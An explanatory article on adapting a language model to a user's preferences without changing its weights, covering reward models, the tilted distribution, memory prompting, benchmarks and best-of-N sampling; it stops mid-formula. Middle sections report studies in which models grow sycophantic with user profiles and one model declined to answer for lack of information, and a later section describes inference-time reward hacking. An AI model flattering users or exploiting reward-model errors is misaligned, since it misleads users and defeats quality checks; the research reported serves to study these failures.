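# Test-time preference alignment: adapting a language model to a user without changing its weights

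## What it means to adapt a language model to a user at test time

Test-time preference alignment means fitting a language model's answers to a user's preferences as the model produces them, without changing its weights. "Test time", or "inference time", is the period after training, when people use the model. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds to any text. Developers usually change a model's behaviour by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. At test time, one can instead describe the user in the prompt, generate several answers and keep the most suitable, raise or lower the probability of particular words as the model writes, or have the model revise a draft.

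Adapting a model to its user is useful because people who ask the same question may want different answers. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions disliking jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. A list of jazz clubs would suit most visitors but not this user. Fine-tuning a separate model for each user is possible but awkward, and outsiders cannot edit the weights of a model that its developer keeps private.

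### From next tokens to whole answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and whatever part of the answer already exists, it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the step until the model produces a token that marks the end. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the complete answer y:

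p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A language model defines a probability distribution over next tokens, and therefore also over whole answers. The distribution over answers is too large to write out, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ strings of just ten tokens. The reference model is the frozen model whose answers we want to adapt, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability it gives to the answer y for the prompt x.

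### Reward models

To shift this distribution towards what people like, one needs some measure of liking. The usual raw material is pairwise preference data: a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. A reward model is a network that learns from many such choices to read a prompt and an answer and return a single number, r(x,y). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the numbers to the choices:

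P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))]

The person has a 73% chance of picking an answer whose reward is 1 higher than the other's, and an 88% chance if it is 2 higher. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula.

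Reward models are best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave up to 36 pairs per prompt, and the team trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on the pairs. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (PPO) adjusted its weights to make high-reward answers more probable.

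The resulting reward reflects the preferences of a group rather than any one person. Ouyang and colleagues describe their procedure as aligning the model to a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. Those labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data about 70% of the time. Some of the disagreement presumably comes from carelessness or from pairs of answers that are about equally good. But when two people consistently prefer different answers, a reward that gives each answer a single score cannot match both people's preferences.

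### The tilted distribution

A model that simply maximised reward would drift towards whatever scores highest, including odd text that the reward model overrates. RLHF therefore maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the adapted distribution and E is the average over answers drawn from it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same answers, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. The strength parameter β sets the price of moving. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, following earlier work, the problem has an exact solution:

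π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the new probabilities sum to one. The result is called the tilted distribution. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero however high its reward, so tilting can only favor answers the model could already produce.

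Suppose a user asks for a recipe and the model has just three possible answers: A is long and chatty, B is shorter, and C is a bare list of steps, which this user likes best.

| Answer | Reference probability | User's reward | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With β = 1, the three products are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each by their sum, 2.15, gives the fourth column. B is now the most probable answer, because C started at only 0.1. Always returning C would give the full reward of 2, but the divergence would be log 10, or 2.30, so the net score would be −0.30. The unchanged model scores 0.5, and the tilted distribution scores 0.77. With β = 0.5, the penalty on divergence is halved and C takes about two thirds of the probability. The right β depends on how reliable the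 reward is. Since r only estimates the user's true preference, setting β too low can raise the reward while serving the user worse, a failure known as over-optimisation.

### Reaching the target with and without new weights

Fine-tuning approximates the tilted distribution by changing the model. RLHF does so by trial and error against a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. Writing π for the tilted distribution, one can solve the formula above for the reward:

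r(x,y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for any two answers to one prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, leaving the adapted model as the only unknown. Training becomes classification on pairs of answers. Each step raises the probability of the answer the person chose and lowers that of the other, with larger steps where the model currently ranks the pair wrongly.

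RLHF and DPO define what the training aims for, while LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, determines which numbers are trained, so a developer can combine it with either. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and learns a matrix BA to add to it, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an addition of rank 8 has about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. On GPT-3, the technique cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Files that small make it feasible to keep a per-user adapter, a LoRA trained on one person's data, beside a shared model. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) compares several such schemes on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. One of them, P2P, uses a network trained on many users to generate an adapter from a new user's profile, so the new user needs no training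 run. The model that writes the answer still runs with altered weights, so P2P belongs with fine-tuning for comparison.

Many test-time methods aim at the same tilted distribution but work on one prompt at a time. Faria and Smith (2025) argue in *Sample, Don't Search* that a fine-tuned model gives up some accuracy on individual prompts to do well on average, because it has to approximate the target for all prompts with one set of weights, while a test-time method can focus its computation on the prompt at hand. Such a method can't compute Z(x) directly, since Z(x) sums over every possible answer. Their method, QAlign, avoids the problem by comparing only two answers to the same prompt at a time, so that Z(x) cancels, much as it does in DPO.

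Steering token by token has a different difficulty. In the recipe example, suppose that B and C both open with the word "Ingredients" and A does not. The reference model gives that opening a probability of 0.4, while the tilted distribution with β = 1 gives it 0.72. To compute 0.72, the decoder would need the rewards of answers it has not finished generating. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, point out that the exact calculation requires an intractable sum over all future tokens, so methods that adjust next-token probabilities only approximate the target. Methods that score complete answers do not have this particular problem.

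Some test-time methods do not explicitly aim at the tilted distribution. For example, adding a sentence about the user to the prompt changes the distribution over answers without using r or β. How much the answers change depends on how the developer trained the model to treat such sentences.

### Three senses of "no weight updates"

Every test-time method leaves the generating model's weights unchanged, but the methods differ in what else has to be trained. Labels such as "training-free" tend to obscure this difference. For example, *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes GenARM, which steers a frozen model with a trained reward model.

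In the strictest sense, test-time adaptation involves no training. Prompting meets this definition, and so does the method in *REAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which scores candidate answers using the probabilities the frozen model assigns them with and without the user's preference in the prompt.

More often, researchers train a helper model once and use it for every user. Faria and Smith guide an 8-billion-parameter model with reward models trained on Tülu 3, a public collection of preference data. Chittepu and colleagues use two helpers, one that scores helpfulness and one that scores harm. These methods train the helper instead of the language model, and the same helper can work with many language models. The drawback, as with InstructGPT, is that a shared reward reflects the preferences of whoever labelled the data, unless the helper also receives some information about the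 individual user.

The third possibility is a helper trained for each user. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) keeps the generator frozen, uses LoRA to adapt a reward model to individual users, and has the reward model choose among up to 30 candidates. When the researchers removed the LoRA component, the reward model could no longer distinguish one user's preferences from another's. Such a system is close to a per-user adapter, since it needs data from the user before it can work and has to store something for each user. The main difference is that the personal weights are in the model that judges the answers instead of the one that writes them.

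### What a method knows about the user, and what it can reach in the model

A system learns about a user mainly from their explicit statements, their past writing and their comparisons between answers. Statements such as "keep it short" or "I am vegetarian" can be used immediately, but people seldom spell out everything they want. Past writing shows vocabulary, tone and habits that the user might be unable to describe, though it is better evidence of how they write than of what they like to read. Comparisons fit the Bradley–Terry formula directly, but a single choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so a system needs many comparisons or well-chosen ones. Having little or no data of any of these kinds about a user is called cold start.

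The other practical constraint is access to the model:

- Text only. The method sends a prompt and receives an answer, as any customer of a commercial model can. This is enough for prompting, for written revision, and for sampling several answers and choosing among them with an outside scorer. It is also enough for QAlign if the service will continue a partly written answer, although Faria and Smith ran their experiments only on models with public weights.
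- Log-probabilities. The method can find out how probable the model considers each token of a given text. REAR needs this for every candidate, under two different prompts.
- Full logits. At each step the method sees the numbers for the whole vocabulary and can change them before the software draws the next token. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) lists GenARM and DeAL, two methods that steer decoding, as needing logits and therefore of limited use with closed models.
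- Hidden states. These are the vectors that pass between the layers of the network. Pan and colleagues describe several methods that shift them in a chosen direction during generation, among them PAS, which fits the shift to one person's traits. In practice this means running the model oneself.

### How researchers measure the fit

PrefEval, from Zhao and colleagues, is one of three benchmarks that recur in this literature. It tests whether a model follows a preference that came up earlier in a conversation. It has 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question, on 20 everyday topics. Each preference appears in three forms, which makes 3,000 pairs in total. The user states it outright, reveals it by accepting or rejecting options, or mentions it in passing in a conversation about something else. The researchers designed each question so that a generic answer would probably violate the preference,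 and they put up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated chat between the preference and the question. The model either writes an answer or picks one of four options. For written answers, Claude 3 Sonnet checks whether the answer violates the preference, acknowledges it, invents a different one, and is helpful at all. The researchers checked 200 of these verdicts by hand and found about 5% of them wrong. They invented the preferences with the help of GPT-4 and Claude models, so PrefEval measures whether a model respects a preference that is clear to the experimenter, not whether a real person is pleased with the answer.

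*LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) uses records of real people. Each test item comes with a profile of things the user wrote or chose before. Three of the seven tasks are classification: which of two papers a researcher will cite, which of 15 tags a user will give a film, and how many stars go with a review. The other four involve writing short texts: news headlines, research paper titles, email subject lines, and tweets rephrased in the user's style. One data split tests on people who are not in the training set, and the other tests on the latest items from people who are. LaMP scores the classification tasks by accuracy and numerical error, and the writing tasks by ROUGE.

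LongLaMP (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to longer texts: emails, abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts, with average lengths from about 90 to 300 tokens. It has the same two kinds of split, except that the Reddit data have no dates and so are split randomly instead of chronologically. The paper calls the split with new users a cold-start test. The model has not been trained on these users, but their profiles average between 34 and 120 earlier texts, depending on the task, so they are easier cases than a user who has just opened an account.

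ROUGE, which Lin (2004) introduced in *ROUGE* to grade automatic summaries, measures the overlap between a generated text and a reference text. In LaMP and LongLaMP, the reference is what the user wrote. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and combines the fraction of each text it covers into one score between 0 and 1. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" gets a ROUGE-L of 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" gets 0.5, but both get the same ROUGE-2. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* reduces words to their stems before counting, so "kill" matches "killed" and "the gunman kill police" would get a perfect ROUGE-1 despite reversing the meaning of the reference.

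Scores on these benchmarks are low, and the differences between methods are small. In the original LaMP experiments, with a small fine-tuned model, adding items from the profile to the prompt raised ROUGE-L on headlines from 0.140 to 0.171. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a scorer built for personalisation beats the best general reward model by 0.010 to 0.048, depending on the data set. Scores on different measures can also move in opposite directions. When Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a user's earlier Reddit posts, ROUGE-L on new posts fell from 0.140 to 0.137, while METEOR, which also credits synonyms, rose from 0.153 to 0.208. Each item has only one reference, so an answer the user would have liked as much or more loses marks for every word that differs from what the user wrote.

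## Stating the preference in the prompt

The simplest way to adapt a model is to tell it what the user wants. The system adds a plain-language description of the preference, u, to the prompt x, and the model draws its answer from π_ref(y|x,u) instead of π_ref(y|x). This requires only text access, but it has no equivalent of β for setting how strongly the preference counts. Prompting is also the baseline for every other method, since a more elaborate technique is worth using only if it does better than a few sentences of description.

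### Four kinds of preference text

Custom instructions are text that the user writes once in a settings menu and the software places before every conversation. A style setting such as "concise" can work the same way, except that the developer writes the text. Instructions let users state exactly what they mean, but cover only the preferences they think to mention.

Stored memories need less effort from the user. The assistant picks out facts from a conversation, such as "the user is vegetarian", and saves them as short statements. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all do this, and *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that such features are often on by default. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT may save memories after any turn and Claude at the end of a session. Outsiders have extracted some of these assistants' system prompts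 (the operator's text at the start of a conversation), which suggest that the assistants usually paste in the whole list of memories without searching it. The details are uncertain because the companies don't offer their memory features through the interfaces that researchers use. For this reason, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had to build their own imitation for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*.

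Retrieval keeps the user's past messages or writing outside the prompt and fetches only a few items for each question. An embedding model turns every text into a vector, placing similar texts close together. The system embeds the new question, ranks the stored texts by their similarity to it, and adds the top few, often five, to the prompt. In LaMP the retrieved items are things the user wrote, so they also serve as examples of style, and a system can use them again to choose among finished answers. Retrieval can miss relevant texts that don't resemble the question, such as a remark about jazz when the user asks about New Orleans. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested memory systems on preferences about how an assistant should work with its user and found that the retrieval-based systems did no better than having no memory at all. Sometimes they had stored the right preference but failed to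 fetch it. Even supplying the correct preference often failed to override the model's default behavior.

A generated profile is a summary of the user that a model writes from their history. Jain and colleagues fed each participant's conversations to a model in chunks of 5,000 tokens and had it update the profile after each chunk. A profile can include a pattern that no single message contains, but a mistake in the profile will affect every later answer.

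### What the extra text costs

A model must process its whole input before producing the first token of an answer. This stage, called prefill, handles many tokens in parallel, so a short list of memories adds little delay. A full conversation history adds much more. Participants in Jain and colleagues' study accumulated an average of 34,416 tokens of conversation in about two weeks, whereas ten one-line memories come to perhaps 200 tokens.

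Prefix caching avoids repeating this work for every message. At each layer, the network computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, that later tokens use. These vectors depend only on the token itself and the tokens before it, so if two prompts begin with the same 3,000 tokens, the server can store the vectors from the first request and reuse them for the second. The match must be exact, and changing one word forces the server to recompute the vectors from that word onward. The server can therefore reuse more when stable material, such as the operator's instructions and the user's memories, comes first and the retrieved passages and the question come last.

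A cached prefix still takes up memory, and the model must process its stored vectors for every token it generates. In Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used open model, the vectors take 128 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision, or 26 megabytes for 200 tokens of memories and 4.5 gigabytes for a 34,416-token history. The vectors for the operator's instructions can be reused for all users, but storing those for one person's profile helps only if that person writes again before the server clears them.

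### How preference-following fades over a conversation

In the PrefEval experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that models often failed to act on a preference stated in the prompt. Without further prompting, accuracy on written answers fell from about 80% to below 30% after five turns of unrelated chat, and to nearly zero between 30 and 300 turns.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. A hundred turns came to about 16,000 tokens.

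| Turns between preference and question | Written answers, preference stated outright | Multiple choice, preference implied by earlier choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.0 | 71.5 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 46.3 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 42.3 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 36.0 |
| 50 | 4.2 | 39.0 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 38.4 |

The paper's own method, REAR, raised the written score to 33.4 after five turns but only to 7.2 after a hundred. The multiple-choice scores drop less, although guessing alone would give 25. One reason may be that three of the four options violate the preference in the same way, so a model can pick out the right answer as the odd one out even when it no longer retains the preference.

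When few turns separated the preference from the question, the models in the original study could usually find the preference but did not use it without a reminder. On restaurant questions after ten turns, adding a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 7% to 91%. After 300 turns, or about 103,000 tokens, Gemini scored 5% with the same reminder, which looks more like a failure to find the preference. At that distance, the reminder raised the score of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before answering, from 14% to 98%. Reminders also caused some models to invent preferences, and Claude 3 Sonnet often declined to answer on the grounds that it lacked the necessary information. Retrieving the five most similar exchanges worked best for most models.

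Newer models still show the decline. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 100 synthetic users. In the long-context test, users only hinted at their preferences by recounting experiences over several sessions. Ratings for noticing and respecting the preference fell as the context grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. They fell further when most of the unrelated chat was moved to the end of a context of the same length, so the hints' distance from the question matters as well as total length. Ratings fell most for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, perhaps because the other models made little use of preferences even in short contexts. For the GPT-5 models, a one-sentence reminder worked about as well as retrieval at 142,000 tokens, but retrieval worked better at 247,000.

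*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) reports a contrary result for short dialogues. Its test introduces a rule, adds several turns on related topics without repeating it, and then checks whether the model still applies it. Average scores stayed between 90.0 and 91.9 from the third turn to the twelfth. An explicit rule about the conversation is probably easier to keep applying than a taste the user mentions once, and twelve turns is a short test. Still, the collapse within five turns in the older experiments evidently doesn't happen in all language models. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and the results from Guo and colleagues don't establish how GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5 behaves at 100,000 tokens.

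### Applying a preference where it does not fit

At short range, the newest models use stored preferences too readily, which is nearly the opposite problem. PrefEval could not have revealed this because, as *BenchPreS* (2026) points out, it does not test whether a model can set a preference aside when the context makes it inappropriate. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) distinguishes three cases. A liking for Sichuan food should not affect the answer to a question about the weather, but it may influence a dinner order. Vegetarianism matters more to that order and should determine what the assistant suggests.

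Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, built 1,227 pairs of situations to test this judgement. Both situations in a pair have the same preference and the same request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. In one example, the user will drink only single-origin coffee that is poured by hand, and wants advice on what to buy at a market. In one situation they can afford it, and in the other their wristband has only enough credit for the self-serve urn. The preference sits in a list of 16 memories in the system prompt, and up to six rounds of filler separate the situation from the request. The model either chooses among four replies or writes its own. These are the results for five of the eight models:

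| Model | Chose the preference-based reply where it fitted | Chose it where it did not fit | Wrote answers using the preference in both situations | Wrote suitable answers in both situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4% | 11.5% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2% | 14.7% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.0% | 18.3% | 83.6% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 22.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
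| Grok 4.6 | 75.1% | 57.4% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

Most models could recognise the suitable reply but rarely wrote one. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee when it saw the four options, but when writing freely it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. Someone who drinks nothing else might welcome that advice, so whether an answer respects a preference or misapplies it is partly a matter of opinion. The scoring also leaves out answers that offer one suggestion for each possibility, which some users would find helpful. But the differences are too large for such cases to explain them all. When Lu and colleagues removed the memories, GPT-6 Astra's answers scored about 11% of a full match with the withheld preference, whether or not the preference fitted the situation. With the memories in place, they scored 78% where it fitted and 67% where it did not.

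A prompt explaining that a user's preference can be real without being applicable helped a little. It raised the share of pairs in which both of GPT-6 Astra's answers were suitable from 17.9% to 26.8%. In multiple choice, however, the same prompt made seven of the eight models less likely to use the preference when it did apply.

Memories can also intrude from unrelated parts of a user's life. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 cases in which, for example, a memory about someone's schooling should not affect a medical answer. The median failure rate was 53%, with a range from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3. These rates are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often they fail in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for cases that made models fail and counted a case as a failure if any of three answers was bad. In a separate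 set of 100 cases where a memory was helpful, GPT-5.2 failed to make full use of it in 23%. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in only 2% of those cases and let irrelevant memories affect its answers in 18% of the first set, so a model can use helpful memories well without misusing irrelevant ones as often as most models do.

### Agreement with the user

A model that knows more about its user may also become more sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering them when it should not. Jain and colleagues had 38 US college students use a chatbot for about two weeks. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit forum posts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each dilemma ended with some version of "Was I wrong?", and an answer counted as sycophantic if it suggested no fault at all. GPT-4o graded the answers and matched the majority of three human graders 81.5%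 of the time. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

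The profile, unlike the raw conversations, came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may account for some of the difference between the last two columns. Context also had an effect unrelated to the user, since synthetic conversations without personal details raised the rate by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a smaller effect across 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages for synthetic users and labelled each user's claim in advance, so that agreeing with a sound claim would not count as a fault. Placing the matching user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation with a different persona also raised it. Long analytical text with no persona lowered it slightly, whereas Jain and colleagues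 found that impersonal chat increased agreement in some models. Both studies found that a user profile tends to increase agreement, but they used different models and kinds of question, so the size of the effect in everyday use is uncertain.

The model is less likely to overlook a profile placed next to the question, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured their largest increase in agreement with the profile in that position. A profile there also comes after the changing part of the conversation, where prefix caching saves the least computation.

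Pulipaka and colleagues also tested another 200 cases, in which the memories contain a belief or a claim to expertise and the question calls for an objective answer. The median sycophancy failure rate was 97.8%, though the same search for difficult cases inflates this number. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of the 18 models, at 59%. Switching memories off reduced the failures substantially.

### Accuracy

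Personal context can also make factual answers worse. Sun and colleagues define a personalisation-induced hallucination as a question that the model answers correctly without the user's history and wrongly with it. To test whether such errors spread, they used small Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters as learners and models with 7 to 32 billion parameters as teachers. They took 100 factual questions that the learner could not answer alone, let it discuss them with a teacher, and then tested it. Learners were 10.5% less accurate on average when the teacher's prompt included passages retrieved from a user's history. The experiment shows that irrelevant history can mislead models of this size. It is weaker evidence about much larger models, or about human learners, who can notice an odd answer and check it.

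Open-ended questions have no correct answer to compare with, so *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorted each step of a model's written reasoning by the value it appealed to. Adding a user attribute such as age, occupation or disability changed the sequence of values in all four models more than meaningless changes to the prompt did. The final answers remained fluent and plausible, so a user would have trouble noticing the shift. Some of the shift may be appropriate, since good advice can depend on a person's age or disability.

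### Whether people prefer the result, and what filtering can do

Most of these studies use a language model as the judge, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used human annotators to compare answers written with and without memory. Under ordinary prompting, annotators preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%. Memory helped slightly more often than it hurt for the GPT and Claude models, while the reverse was true for Gemini. When the prompt told the model to personalise aggressively, annotators preferred the answer without memory 49.3% of the time. When the prompt told the model to show restraint, answers with memory had only a small advantage.

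One remedy is to show the model fewer memories. Pulipaka and colleagues kept only memories whose embeddings were similar enough to the question's. Raising the similarity threshold from 0 to 60% cut average leakage from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97% because the filter removes nearly all memories at that threshold. Having a second language model select the memories instead cut leakage from 50% to 31% and raised failures to use a helpful memory from 19% to 27%. Sycophancy hardly changed, presumably because a belief that invites agreement is often relevant to the question.

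Filtering preferences by topic also does little to prevent them from being misapplied. When Lu and colleagues applied a relevance filter to their pairs of situations, it marked the preference as relevant to both situations 98.6% of the time. A user's taste in coffee is relevant to any question about coffee, even when the user can only afford coffee from the urn and the preference shouldn't affect the answer.

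## Sampling many answers and keeping the best

Best-of-N sampling adds something that prompting lacks, a rough control over how strongly a preference counts. The control is the number of answers, N, and the method works with or without preference text in the prompt. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw N answers to the same prompt independently from the reference model.
2. Score each answer with a reward model.
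3. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the rest.

OpenAI researchers used the method in 2020 to improve summaries and in 2021 to improve answers written with the help of a web browser.

### How N changes the answers

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the probability that best-of-N returns a particular answer y. Assume that no two answers have the same reward. Let F(y) be the probability that one ordinary sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then

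P(best-of-N returns y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

The first term is the chance that no sample beats y, and the second subtracts the cases in which y was never sampled. In the earlier recipe example, A, B and the bare list C had probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With three samples, best-of-N returns A only if all three are A, which has probability 0.6³, or about 0.22.

| N | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from the reference model | ln N − (N−1)/N |
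|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 1.06 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 1.65 | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 3.62 |

Keeping the best of three samples gives about the same average reward as the tilted distribution with β = 1, at a slightly higher divergence (0.32 against 0.30). Best-of-N therefore comes close to the best available trade-off between reward and divergence in this example, without computing Z(x) or choosing β.

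The last column is a formula that many papers give as the exact KL divergence. It can be derived by ranking all possible answers by reward, with u as an answer's position from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). For an ordinary sample, u is uniformly distributed. The highest of N such values has density N·u^(N−1), so the divergence is the average of ln(N·u^(N−1)), which is ln N − (N−1)/N. This derivation assumes that the model practically never writes the same answer twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound in general. If a model has just two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The error is at most 2N(N−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. For N = 16, the formula is accurate to 0.01 if δ is no more than about 1 in 48,000. Long free-form answers usually meet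 this condition, unlike yes-or-no answers.

### Why the gains shrink

Suppose the rewards of a model's answers to a prompt follow a bell curve. The chance that one sample lies more than z standard deviations above the average falls roughly as exp(−z²/2). About one sample in N should score as high as the best of N, so N·exp(−z²/2) ≈ 1, which gives z ≈ √(2 ln N). This approximation is a little high. The best sample's exact average is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for 10 samples, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000. Going from 10 samples to 100 requires 90 more answers and adds 0.97 standard deviations, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 requires 9,000 more and adds 0.61.

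The win rate levels off sooner. If the reward model is also the judge, best-of-N beats a fresh sample with probability at most N/(N+1), because each of the N+1 samples is equally likely to score highest. This limit is 80% for four samples and 94% for sixteen.

Faria and Smith connect this growth to the tilted distribution. Under strong assumptions, including bell-shaped rewards, best-of-N behaves roughly like the tilted distribution with a β that shrinks in proportion to 1/√(2 ln N). With their correction for finite N, β is about 0.73 standard deviations of the reward at N = 10 and 0.32 at N = 1,000. Extra samples therefore move the target further from the reference model, rather than bringing best-of-N closer to a fixed target, and make the result depend more on the reward model's scores.

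### Why more sampling can make the answer worse

A judge who picks the candidate with the highest estimated quality tends to pick one they overestimated. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction has often overvalued the item. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to best-of-N.

The winner's curse alone doesn't necessarily make answers worse as N grows. Suppose each score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of the selected answer's lead in score is luck, but its true reward still rises with N, at 71% of the rate an error-free scorer would achieve. For the true reward to fall, the errors must be concentrated among the highest-scoring answers. Suppose instead that an answer's true reward equals its position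 in the reward model's ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, except that the top 5% of answers have a true reward of 0. The average true reward is 0.45 for a single sample, 0.62 for N = 4, 0.52 for N = 10 and 0.07 for N = 50. The reward model scores 95% of answers correctly, but a pool of 50 samples almost always contains one of the other 5%, and best-of-N selects it.

Real reward models may well fail in this way, because they learn from typical answers and large samples include unusual ones. Khalaf and colleagues use the term "hacking threshold" for the value of N beyond which the true reward declines. They state a theorem that the average true reward has at most one turning point as N grows, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise then fall, or fall then rise.

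The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but the single turning point it predicts does not hold that broadly. Suppose an answer is good if it ranks between the 80th and 95th percentiles of the reward model's scores or above the 99.9th, and bad otherwise. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 15% of the time for N = 1, 50% for N = 10, 10% for N = 100 and 63% for N = 1,000. A single turning point is safe to assume for best-of-N if the true reward rises and then falls at most once as the score increases. A developer who sees accuracy drop at N = 100 would usually be right to stop there, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

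### A bound on the loss

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how large N can safely be. They compare best-of-N with a better target distribution over answers, π*. The regret is the average true reward under π* minus the average true reward under best-of-N. Their bound on this regret depends on two quantities.

Coverage measures how readily the reference model produces the answers that π* favors:

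C = average of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over answers y drawn from π*

If a quarter of the reference model's samples are good and π* returns only those, in the same relative proportions, then C = 4. A distribution that always returned the bare recipe would have C = 10, because the reference model writes it one time in ten. A large C means good answers are rare in the pool.

The reward-model error ε is the root mean square difference between the estimated and the true reward, averaged over ordinary samples from the reference model. It says little about answers that the model rarely writes. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and constants left out, the regret is at most of the order of

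C · ln(1/ε)/N + √(N·ε²)

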